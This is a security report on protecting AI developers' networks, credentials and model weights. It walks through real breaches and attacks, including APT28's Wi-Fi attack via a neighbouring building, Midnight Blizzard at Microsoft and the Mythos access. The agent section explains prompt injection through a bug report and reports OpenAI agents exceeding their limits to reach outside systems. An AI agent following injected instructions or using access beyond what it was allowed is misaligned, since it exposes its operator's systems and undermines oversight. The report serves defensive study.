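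A laptop can log in to the network with an employee's password or with a certificate, a signed file linked to a private key on the laptop. Certificates are much safer because an attacker who guesses the employee's password still can't join from another machine. Some printers and sensors support neither method, so companies often admit them by their hardware address, which an attacker can copy. These devices should have their own VLAN with access to very little.

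RAND's SL3 rules also require every device, including printers, keyboards and thermostats, to comply with the security policy before joining the network. No device may hold credentials it doesn't need for its function. Personal phones have to either meet a similar policy or stay off the network.

### How the separation fails

| Fault | What an attacker can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A machine connected to both networks | Break into it from the guest side and continue on the staff side | Remove one connection |
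| A printer shared by visitors and staff | Take over the printer, then use its staff connection or saved passwords | A separate printer for visitors |
| A switch port set to the wrong VLAN | Plug in and land on the staff network | 802.1X; unused ports switched off |
| A firewall rule left over from a test or event | Use the opening it made | An expiry date for every exception |
| The same public internet address for both networks | Pass a cloud rule that admits requests from "the office" | A separate public address for visitors |
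| Weak client isolation | Attack or eavesdrop on other wireless devices | A separate VLAN and updated equipment |

Guest and staff networks that are separate inside the building may still share a public address, which is easy to overlook. A cloud storage system can't distinguish visitors' requests from employees' by that address, so a rule that blocks requests from outside the office lets the visitors' requests through. Visitors still need a credential, but the rule doesn't provide the extra protection the company expected.

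Client isolation is less dependable than its name suggests. The Wi-Fi standards don't properly define it, so each manufacturer makes its own version. *AirSnitch* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 routers and router systems, ranging from home models to business equipment from Cisco and LANCOM, and every one failed at least one test. On several, a device on the guest network could intercept traffic meant for a device on the main network.

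The researchers did the same on the live networks of two universities, with permission and using only their own devices. They connected to the open guest Wi-Fi and intercepted traffic bound for a laptop on the staff Wi-Fi. The staff network required individual 802.1X logins, but these check only who joins and don't protect how the equipment directs traffic afterwards.

An attacker must already be connected to the network and within radio range. Encrypted applications also keep the contents of intercepted traffic secret, which is a good reason to follow RAND's SL2 rule of encrypting network communications by default. Seven of the 11 products were home routers or open-source router systems. The researchers note that business equipment needs a lot of manual configuration, which may have affected their results.

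A separate VLAN seems to be the best defence. Zhou and colleagues tried this on one access point, and it blocked the attacks. One device is too few to show that it works everywhere, but two of the open-source systems also prevented interception across networks when guests had a separate internal switch. A company shouldn't consider its guest network separate if it is only a second wireless name with client isolation.

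### The nearest neighbour case

In early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders thousands of miles away broke into an organisation in Washington, D.C., through its Wi-Fi. The security company Volexity investigated and later published its account, *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024). The paper calls the victim Organization A and attributes the attack to the Russian state group widely known as APT28 or Fancy Bear.

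The intruders first tried common passwords on an internet-facing service. According to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024), they obtained valid passwords for three employees. The passwords alone did not give them access to the service, because Organization A required a second factor on systems reachable from the internet. It did not require one on its staff Wi-Fi, which seemed to require an attacker to be nearby, so the same passwords worked there.

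The intruders therefore looked for a nearby computer. They broke into a neighbouring company, Organization B, and found a machine that was connected to its network by cable but also had a Wi-Fi adapter. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* explains that they used the adapter to join Organization A's Wi-Fi across the street. Volexity also found a third victim, Organization C, from which the intruders had connected to both of the others. They got in through one neighbour's remote-access system, which did not require a second factor. heise online's *US company attacked via neighboring third-party WLAN devices* reports that they used the same three access points at Organization A each time.

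Once inside, the attackers relied mostly on tools that Windows already includes, so there was little unusual software to detect. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, reports that they copied the Windows files that store credentials, including the central directory's database, which holds the password hashes of all its accounts. They also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about, sent data out through public web services and overwrote files to hide their tracks. Volexity concluded that they wanted information about projects and experts related to Ukraine.

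The intruders stayed quiet for about a month after Volexity and Organization A began to remove them, then came back through the guest Wi-Fi. Organization A believed this network was completely isolated from the wired network that held its most valuable data, but one system was reachable from both. The intruders also still had one account's credentials, which nobody had reset. They used these to move through the shared system to the wired network and reach the data again.

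Koessel and colleagues say the attack worked only because the Wi-Fi had no second factor. A certificate on each company laptop would have served as one, since the machine across the street would not have had it. A password blocklist might have rejected the three employees' passwords. To prevent the attackers' return, Organization A would have had to disconnect the shared system from one of the networks and reset every account after the first intrusion. The second factor on its internet-facing services worked but couldn't prevent either entry.

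Volexity also recommends separate environments for Wi-Fi and wired networks, so that joining the Wi-Fi doesn't by itself give access to wired machines. Kaspersky's *Nearest Neighbor* recommends requiring a second authentication factor for internal resources, which would have made the stolen passwords much less useful even after the intruders had joined the network.

All the published details come from Volexity, which hasn't named its client, so outsiders can't check them. The case shows that a state group will break into neighbouring organisations' networks to get around a second factor, though not how common such attacks are. An AI developer in a shared office building has many neighbours that could be used this way.

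### Why location should earn no trust

Organization A placed some trust in its staff Wi-Fi because of the network's location. Advocates of zero trust argue that a company should not trust a request more because it comes from inside the building. An attacker needs only one infected laptop, or one machine across the street, to get onto the internal network, and employees who work from home have a legitimate reason to connect from outside.

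After a serious intrusion in 2009, Google began applying this idea in a programme called BeyondCorp. Employees reach internal applications over the internet without joining a private network. A gateway in front of each application checks the person and the laptop against that application's rules. An employee in Google's office goes through the same checks as one in a café.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020) describes such systems in general terms. One component decides whether to allow a request, and another stands between the user and the resource and enforces the decision. The decision can depend on the account's role, the state of the device and unusual behaviour. Each decision covers one session with one resource, so access to the research wiki doesn't include access to the training cluster.

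CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, revised in 2023, divides the transition into stages. The table simplifies three of the model's many subjects and shows the RAND level that requires each stage.

| CISA level | RAND | Login | Permissions | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | SL1 | Password or multifactor | Permanent, with periodic reviews | A few large zones |
| Initial | SL2 | Multifactor, possibly with a password | Begin to expire | Critical systems isolated |
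| Advanced | SL3 | Phishing-resistant | Depend on the task and session | More and smaller zones |
| Optimal | | Phishing-resistant and checked continuously | Granted automatically, only as needed | A small zone around each application |

At SL1, RAND requires only CISA's "Traditional" level of zero trust, which describes a company that has barely started adopting it, so the requirement adds almost nothing to RAND's other measures. At SL2, RAND requires hardware keys for access to weights, while CISA's "Initial" level still accepts weaker second factors.

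RAND's SL2 rules still limit weight access to the internal network. This is compatible with zero trust as long as the company uses location only as a reason to refuse a request. Someone on the internal network also needs the right account and a hardware key.

Zero trust has weak points too. If an attacker takes over the sign-on service or an employee's approved laptop, the attacker's requests can pass the same checks as genuine ones. Older equipment may not support these checks. If a company puts its main applications behind them but leaves file servers and laboratory machines open to the internal network, it still depends on keeping strangers off that network.

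### Is a guest network still worth having?

If every resource checked every request, joining the staff network would not by itself give a visitor access to any resource, so a separate guest network would add little protection for data. The guest network would still keep visitors' devices away from employees' laptops, which can have unpatched flaws that an attacker can exploit directly over the network. It would also make monitoring easier, because security staff could treat any unknown device on the staff network as suspicious.

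Most offices have printers, cameras and door controls that can't check requests properly, so network separation is still worthwhile. It's also cheap for a company with suitable equipment, although Zhou and colleagues found that only a few of the devices they analysed seemed to support VLANs without extra software. The main danger is assuming that the separation works when it doesn't. Organization A believed its guest network was isolated, but a system nobody had found connected it to the wired network. A company has to test the separation regularly by trying to reach internal machines from the guest network.

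The benefit is more indirect when the weights are in a remote data centre. A visitor in the lobby can't reach them over the local network, even if the guest Wi-Fi is badly configured. But she might reach a researcher's laptop, steal a session and use it to send requests to the data centre, or alter code that later runs next to the weights. The guest network helps to keep her from reaching the laptop, while hardware keys, short-lived access grants and restricted interfaces limit what she can do afterwards.

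At SL4, RAND treats the developer's own offices as external. A protected data centre may exchange data with them only through defined connections, and hardware limits how much data can leave. An intruder on the office network then faces the same limits as one elsewhere on the internet. The developer should still keep visitors on a separate network, because the offices still hold source code, research plans and the laptops of people with access to the weights.

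## How should programs and AI agents get access?

A researcher's laptop is a valuable target partly because it holds keys that belong to programs. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, studied 6,943 machines that attackers had compromised through tampered software. It found 33,185 different secrets on them, nearly five per machine (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). Of these machines, 59 per cent were servers that build and test code automatically, rather than personal computers.

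### Credentials without a person

Training jobs, build systems and notebooks each need their own machine credentials. A training job, which may run for weeks on hundreds of machines, has to read training data, save copies of the weights and send measurements to a monitoring service. A build system fetches source code, turns it into a working program and stores the result where other machines can load it. A notebook, a document in which a researcher mixes code with its results, may query a database each time someone reruns it.

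The rules for employees' logins don't work well for these programs. A program can't touch a hardware key, so anyone who copies its credential usually has all its access. A program never resigns or changes teams, so no personnel record prompts anyone to remove its permissions. Its key often has no expiry date, because an expired key could stop a job halfway through.

Copies of keys also spread easily. If a programmer pastes a key into code for a quick test, everyone who copies the code gets the key too. Deleting the line later doesn't help, because code repositories keep old versions. According to GitGuardian, companies' internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain such secrets. Of the leaks the company records, 28 per cent start outside code, for example in chat messages and support tickets.

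### A storage link valid until 2051

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub and included a download link in the instructions. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that Microsoft's cloud storage accepts as permission. Anyone with such a link can use it without an account. Whoever creates the link decides which files it covers, what users may do with them and when it expires.

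In *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the security company Wiz describes how it found the link in 2023 and what the link gave access to.

| Setting | What the download needed | What the link allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The published models | Everything in the storage account |
| Actions | Reading | Reading, overwriting and deleting |
| Expiry | A date that somebody reviews | 6 October 2051 |

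The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. The permission to overwrite files also put outsiders at risk. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious files that would reach everyone who followed Microsoft's instructions. Neither company reports that anyone did this.

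The original link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, somebody extended it by 30 years, presumably because the download had stopped working. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later, after it had been public for almost three years.

Administrators had little chance of noticing the token, because the account still looked private and the cloud system keeps no record of this type of token. A user's own computer creates it by signing it with the storage account's key. To cancel the token, Microsoft had to replace that key, which disables every other token signed with it.

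Microsoft (2023) acknowledges that a scan of its public repositories found the link, but the result was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft also states that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, but it doesn't explain how it ruled out misuse of the passwords and keys in the backups.

Microsoft now recommends that such links cover as few files as possible and expire within an hour. That is sensible for exchanges between programs, but a link that expires that quickly is useless in public instructions that people may follow years later. For published files, Wiz's advice to use a separate storage account is more practical, because a link that is too broad then exposes only files meant for outsiders.

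### Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens

A company can keep keys out of code with a secret store, an encrypted database that gives each key only to approved programs while they run. The code contains just the name of the key. Administrators can replace a key in one place and see which programs have fetched it. RAND's baseline controls for AI systems include using such stores to protect API keys. But a program has to prove its identity to the store, and if it uses another key saved in a file to do so, a thief can steal that key instead.

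Workload identity avoids this by relying on the system that started the program. For a training job, it works roughly as follows.

1. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, starts the job and records which project it belongs to.
2. The scheduler gives the job a signed statement of its identity, valid for a few minutes.
3. The job sends the statement to a token service, which checks the signature and looks up what jobs of this project may do.
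4. The service issues a token that allows the job, for example, to save weights in one folder for the next hour.
5. Shortly before the token expires, the job gets a new statement and exchanges it for another token.

A job that runs for six weeks never holds a credential that works for more than an hour, and nobody has to paste a key anywhere. But the company now depends on the scheduler. Anyone who can start a job under a project's name gets that project's tokens, so permission to start jobs needs to be granted as carefully as permission to read files.

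An hour is still long enough to copy a whole model, so a token's scope matters at least as much as its lifetime. The training job has to read its last saved weights if it restarts after a crash, but it doesn't need to read any other model or send data to the internet.

Some outside services accept only fixed keys, which the company should replace regularly. Regular replacement works better for these keys than for passwords people make up, because each new key is random. But if a key is replaced every 90 days, a stolen copy still works for 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a token that expires after an hour.

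Replacing a key can break any program that still uses the old one, and often nobody has a complete list of those programs. The safest method is to create the new key while the old one still works, move the known programs over, and check the log for any that still use the old key. Once nothing has used the old key for a while, an administrator can cancel it.

Scanners look for text formatted like a key. They are most useful before a programmer uploads code to a shared repository, because afterwards other people may already have copies. If a scanner finds a key that has already been uploaded, the company should cancel the key first and then remove it from the code.

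### The Hugging Face Spaces secrets

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models, and its Spaces service hosts small applications built on them. If an application needs to call another company's service, its developer can store the key with Hugging Face as a "secret", and the platform passes the key to the application at startup. This is the recommended alternative to writing the key into the code.

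On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that the intruder had reached some of their secrets. It cancelled a number of the exposed access tokens it had issued and emailed their owners. It had to rely on users to replace keys issued by other companies.

Hugging Face also moved the secrets to a key management service and improved its detection of leaked tokens. It removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace what each person had done. Fine-grained tokens, which a developer can limit to particular models and actions, became the default. The company planned to remove the older tokens, which could only give general read or write access.

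The disclosure does not explain how the intruder got in, and the number of users affected was unconfirmed, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. The case therefore can't show which control failed, but it does show that one intrusion into a secret store can expose the keys of many careful developers at once. Fine-grained tokens limit the loss even then, since a thief gains nothing from a token that can only read a single public model.

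### How many keys leak?

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, covers the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except a few that don't use GitHub. The researchers searched the companies' public code, its full history, deleted copies and the logs of automated builds. They also searched the personal repositories of people who worked with the companies. At 65 per cent of the companies, they found at least one leaked secret that they could verify. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub had still leaked secrets.

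The most serious example for model weights was a token, left in a deleted copy of a repository, that gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz doesn't name. Anyone who found the token could have bypassed the company's passwords and hardware keys. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to affected companies either didn't arrive or got no reply.

Wiz sells tools for finding such leaks and deliberately searched places that ordinary scanners don't cover. A company counts towards the 65 per cent whether it leaked a key to its private models or to a minor service, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies had weights at risk.

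GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 per cent more than in the previous year. The number of saved changes grew by 43 per cent, so the number of secrets per change fell by about 6 per cent. But the number of keys for AI services grew faster than the number of changes, rising by 81 per cent to 1,275,105.

GitGuardian also retested credentials that had been valid in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and more than 64 per cent a year later. GitGuardian has the same commercial interest as Wiz, but these figures suggest that finding more leaked keys will achieve little unless companies also cancel them.

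Independent evidence is scarcer. For *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese security company QI-ANXIN examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. Their scanner found 3,418 different tokens written into 4,846 applications, or about one application in 200. Some of the tokens may no longer have worked.

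An access token left in one application can spread to many others. The container image of an official Replicate application (the package that holds the program and everything it needs to run) contained an access token for the Replicate team's own Hugging Face account. Gu and colleagues found the same token in 76 other applications.

The researchers also looked for applications that stored their secrets as the platform recommends but then wrote them to a log that outsiders could read. Their software flagged 936 applications. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 among the 936. A secret store can't protect a key from the program that receives it, so platforms should also remove known secrets from logs automatically.

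Short-lived tokens can also remain valid after their holder should have lost access. Hugging Face's login tokens for private applications were valid for 24 hours, and Gu and colleagues found that they kept working after an application changed owners. The system checked a token's signature and expiry time but not whether its holder should still have access. A company that uses such tokens to control access to weights needs to either make them expire much sooner or have the storage system check a list of cancelled tokens.

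### One coding task, two kinds of access

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and credentials and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Someone can read an ordinary program's code and list the permissions it needs, but an agent's next action depends on what it has just read, which may include text written by strangers. For example, a malicious instruction in a bug report can divert the agent from its task. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

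A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug in the data-loading code. The agent has to read one code repository, change a few files and run the tests. It is easiest to run the agent under her own login, but the company can instead give it its own identity.

| | The agent uses her login | The agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every repository she can open | One repository; changes only on a separate branch, a working copy |
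| Weights | Whatever her current roles allow | Explicitly refused |
| Network | The internet and internal systems | Only the test machine |
| Duration | As long as her session lasts | Two hours, or until the task is done |
| Log entries | Her name | The agent, the task and her name as the requester |
| Putting the fix into use | Anything she could approve | A person has to approve |

If an AI agent uses an engineer's login and follows a malicious instruction, the attacker can use all of the engineer's permissions, and the log records the actions as theirs. If the agent has its own identity with permission to change only its own branch, it can at worst make a harmful change there, which a reviewer can reject.

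Borrowed logins also undermine the rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code. If the agent submits a change under a colleague's name and the researcher approves it, the system records two people, but only one has looked at the change.

An agent shouldn't have more access than the person who gives it a task. Otherwise an intern could ask an agent with broad access for files she isn't allowed to open. The agent should get only the permissions that the user has and the task needs, except those the company forbids to all agents. The user's permissions come from the existing permission system, and the security team writes the list of forbidden ones. The difficult part is working out what the task needs, which a person or a program has to do for each task.

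*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar combination of a ceiling on each role's permissions, a classifier that reads the task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions. Each covers a weakness of the others. The ceiling doesn't vary by task, a malicious instruction can mislead the classifier, and the bans are coarse. Over several rounds of revision, the number of requests that violated a ceiling fell from 46 to 3. The requests were synthetic, so the result shows little about how well the method would work with real employees.

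*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends attaching permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. This is compatible with the right-hand column of the table. The agent keeps the same name in the logs across tasks but has no permissions between them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply least privilege, and choosing the agent's tools is only one of them. In the data-loading example, the agent would see a tool for editing files but none for email. The system would check whether each step needs the tool the agent has picked, and whether the file the agent wants to change is on the right branch. It would remove any keys from the test results before the agent reads them. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent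 would get only the access that part requires.

Agents' own keys often sit in unprotected files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, and 2,117 of them were valid. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys in configuration files. Having software outside the model add the key to each approved request is safer, because the agent never receives the key and so can't reveal it.

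### How OpenAI restricts its agents

OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its AI agents exceeded their set limits and reached outside systems more than once in 2026. In August, the company described stricter requirements for its research systems. Code written by a model must run in a more strongly isolated environment, or sandbox. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and arranged its networks so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

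OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, training environments for the most capable models have no live internet connection, and the models run in sandboxes with restricted permissions, inside virtual machines (simulated computers) and behind further network and cloud boundaries.

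When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it much more access, including to the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. In these deployments, OpenAI relies more on training the model to behave well, on safeguards in the surrounding systems and on live monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors every internal use in which a model has tools.

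OpenAI can also stop further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. In that time, a program that could read the weights could copy about 44 gigabytes at ten gigabits per second, so an emergency stop can't make up for permissions that are too broad.

All of this is OpenAI's description of its own measures. The difference between the two stages makes sense, because an agent that fixes code alongside employees is of little use without access to the code. But this gives agents the widest access in the environment where a stolen employee login would do the most damage, so narrow permissions for individual tasks matter most there.

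### Can permissions be narrow enough for open-ended work?

Researchers disagree about how AI agents should get access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the optimistic case for setting an agent's permissions task by task. Companies gave employees permissions by role because nobody could work out a new set for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. The paper concludes that permissions for individual tasks are feasible but identifies obstacles to using them in practice.

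The argument is convincing for the data-loading bug but much weaker for a request such as "find out why last week's training run got worse". The agent may need logs, training data, settings or earlier versions of the weights, and which of these it needs becomes clear only after it has looked at the first few. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also warns that a task's boundaries can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

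One option is to give an agent little access at first and let it request more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) takes this approach, making more consequential access harder to obtain. It also notes that agents often choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. An agent's request for more access is therefore weak evidence that it needs it.

People who have to approve many requests soon stop reading them, a problem that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares to permission requests on mobile phones. Automatic decisions can also block legitimate work. If a task takes 50 steps and the system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legitimate steps, independently of each other, the agent avoids a wrong refusal only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If the system wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent, the figure is 95 per cent. A team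 whose agents keep getting stuck will be tempted to give them broad access.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that permissions which are harmless individually can be dangerous together. One agent may be able to read confidential research notes while another can use the internet, and neither can do both. If both can write to the same folder, the notes can leak. An agent with no access to the weights may also be allowed to approve someone else's request for them.

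A company can find some of an agent's indirect routes to the weights by including agents in the search it already runs on employees' accounts. For each agent, the search has to cover every other agent it can instruct and every approval it can give. The search will still miss routes that no policy records, such as a shared document that a second agent happens to read.

Nobody can settle the dispute by comparing results, because the field has no agreed way to measure them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented; otherwise, a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

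A company can set stricter access rules for tasks with higher stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, and just-in-time access for critical ones, with human approval where appropriate. An agent investigating a failed training run could read logs and settings freely but would need a person's approval to run any test on the weights. It would work more slowly than an agent with full access, and some investigations might require so many approvals that a researcher could do the work faster herself.

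## What do known breaches show?

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had broken into its corporate email. Its unusually detailed account of the intrusion mentions no software flaw. The intruders guessed a password and then used permissions that nobody had removed, so each step corresponds to an ordinary control.

### From a test account to the executives' mailboxes

Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attack began in late November 2023, according to Microsoft (2024). Microsoft's longer technical account describes how it continued.

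1. The intruders sprayed passwords on a limited number of accounts, with so few attempts that no limit on failed logins locked them out. They also sent the attempts through home internet connections, so the traffic looked like that of ordinary users. A blocklist would probably have ruled out the password they guessed.
2. One guess opened an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and settings. The account had no second factor. Adding one, or deleting the account, would have ended the attack here.
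3. From this account, the intruders took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It used OAuth, a standard that lets programs reach data with tokens instead of a person's password. A test application has no obvious need for such access, and least privilege would have confined the intruders to the test tenant.
4. They created more applications, along with a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. Then they used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes. A rule that a second person must approve any such role would have stopped them, as long as the old application couldn't bypass it.
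5. The new applications opened the mailboxes, and the intruders copied emails and attached documents. At this point only monitoring could help. Microsoft recommends an alert whenever an application receives this role, and another when an application suddenly reads a lot of mail.

The intruders reached what Microsoft calls a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts. These included the accounts of senior leaders and the legal and cybersecurity teams, according to Valence's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024). A second factor on those accounts made no difference because the applications had their own credentials. The applications could also have kept working after Microsoft closed the test account.

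Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. Investigators used their existing knowledge of the group's habits to find it in the logs of the interface that programs use to read mail. Searching for known hostile internet addresses would have helped little, because the home connections the attackers used kept changing.

In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that the intruders were using information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, more access, and that they had reached some source code repositories. Dissent (2024), *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*, quotes the update at greater length, including a statement that the group was trying out "secrets of different types it has found". At an AI developer, an email account may contain a key that gives access to the weights, even if the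 account itself has no such access.

RAND's SL1 includes multifactor authentication, which Microsoft sells to other companies but had not applied to one old account of its own. Microsoft says that its current rules would require a second factor on the tenant if the same team set it up today. Somebody still has to find the tenants that predate those rules before the rules can be applied to them.

A few accounts without a second factor can be enough to let an attacker in. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and protects 99.9 per cent of them with a second factor, which leaves ten without one. If each of the ten has a 0.5 per cent chance of having a popular password, password spraying has about a 5 per cent chance of opening at least one. But accounts without a second factor are often old and forgotten, and probably nobody has checked their passwords against a blocklist. If each has a 20 per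 cent chance of having a popular password, the chance of opening at least one rises to 89 per cent.

Microsoft would still have been at risk from the group if this route had been closed. Microsoft describes the group as persistent and says that it also gets in through suppliers and service providers. RAND designed SL2 to protect against opportunists, not intelligence services, and this one might have got in another way with more effort. It did not need to make that effort because guessing a password was enough.

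### A restricted model and a contractor's login

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considers capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. It gave about 40 companies access to let them improve their security before a wider release. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum also gained access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

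The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for that work. According to Bloomberg's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group made an educated guess about Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. They knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a company that works with several AI developers.

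Knowing a model's address shouldn't let someone use it without permission. The public reports don't explain why the contractor's login worked for Mythos. Perhaps the contractor's role covered every model in a shared environment, including new ones automatically. Or perhaps the system relied on the address being hard to guess. In either case, a rule that refuses access to each new model until somebody grants it would have kept the group out. The permission tracking in RAND's SL2 should have revealed the problem before the launch.

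A second factor would not have helped, because the contractor's worker was taking part and could have supplied it. Stronger passwords would not have helped either.

The group received answers from the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing accounts. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The source supported the claim about Mythos with screenshots and a live demonstration, but the published reports mention no separate evidence for the other models.

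It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed anything before journalists asked. The group gave Mythos only harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, which Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains as a way to avoid Anthropic's attention. A company that monitors only for dangerous requests will miss people who behave like this. Comparing the accounts in the log with the list of approved users is easier when that list is short.

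The naming format came from the Mercor breach, in which attackers compromised LiteLLM, another company's open-source tool that Mercor used, and got in through it. They allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Password rules for employees do little against malicious code in a trusted tool, though giving the tool narrow permissions can reduce what attackers reach. Anthropic's own controls could not protect information stored at Mercor.

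Anthropic had also exposed information about Mythos with no contractor involved. *Fortune* first learned of the model from details in a database that anyone could read without a credential, according to the magazine's article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In July 2024, the New York Times reported that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The intruder copied details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer or partner information and executives believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to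 a foreign government.

The newspaper's report does not explain how the intruder got in. A hardware key would probably have stopped him if he used a stolen password, but it would have made no difference if he exploited a flaw in the messaging software.

The forum also shows why least privilege is harder to apply to research discussions than to weights. Employees use such a forum so that people outside their team can read and answer their posts. A company can give its most sensitive projects separate forums with few members, but then fewer colleagues can spot a mistake or suggest a better method.

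### An engineer with permission to read the files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train large AI models. For this job, Google gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which summarises the 2024 indictment. He began uploading trade secrets to a personal account on 21 May 2022, while a Chinese technology company was recruiting him.

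Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. By December 2023 he had taken more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China's report on the trial. Google had software to detect confidential files leaving the company, but it relied on information such as the author's identifier and the original folder, both of which he removed by copying the text into a note.

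Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, which made Ding harder to find. On the first day he uploaded 129 files, or about one in every 46,500 events if each file counted as one. However, 129 files sent to a personal account in one day would probably have stood out against a single engineer's usual behaviour. A company can also block work laptops from uploading to personal accounts, which works even if the software doesn't recognise the file.

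In early December 2023, Google noticed 66 uploaded files, and an investigator questioned Ding by video. He was in China, but an intern had been swiping his badge at the office in California. His laptop's internet address showed where he was, but nobody compared it with the badge records. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case.

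He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He had therefore already signed the statement when he downloaded them.

Google finally acted because someone outside the company told it that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. About an hour later, it suspended his access to the internal website. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and tried to log in to the network but could not. His work laptop still functioned, and he deleted thousands of PDF files from it before Google locked it half an hour later. Evidence of the uploads survived in the logs. When a company closes an account on suspicion of theft, it should lock the employee's laptop and cancel building access at the same time.

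In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to 11 months and 29 days in prison. He also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had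 passed the secrets to anyone.

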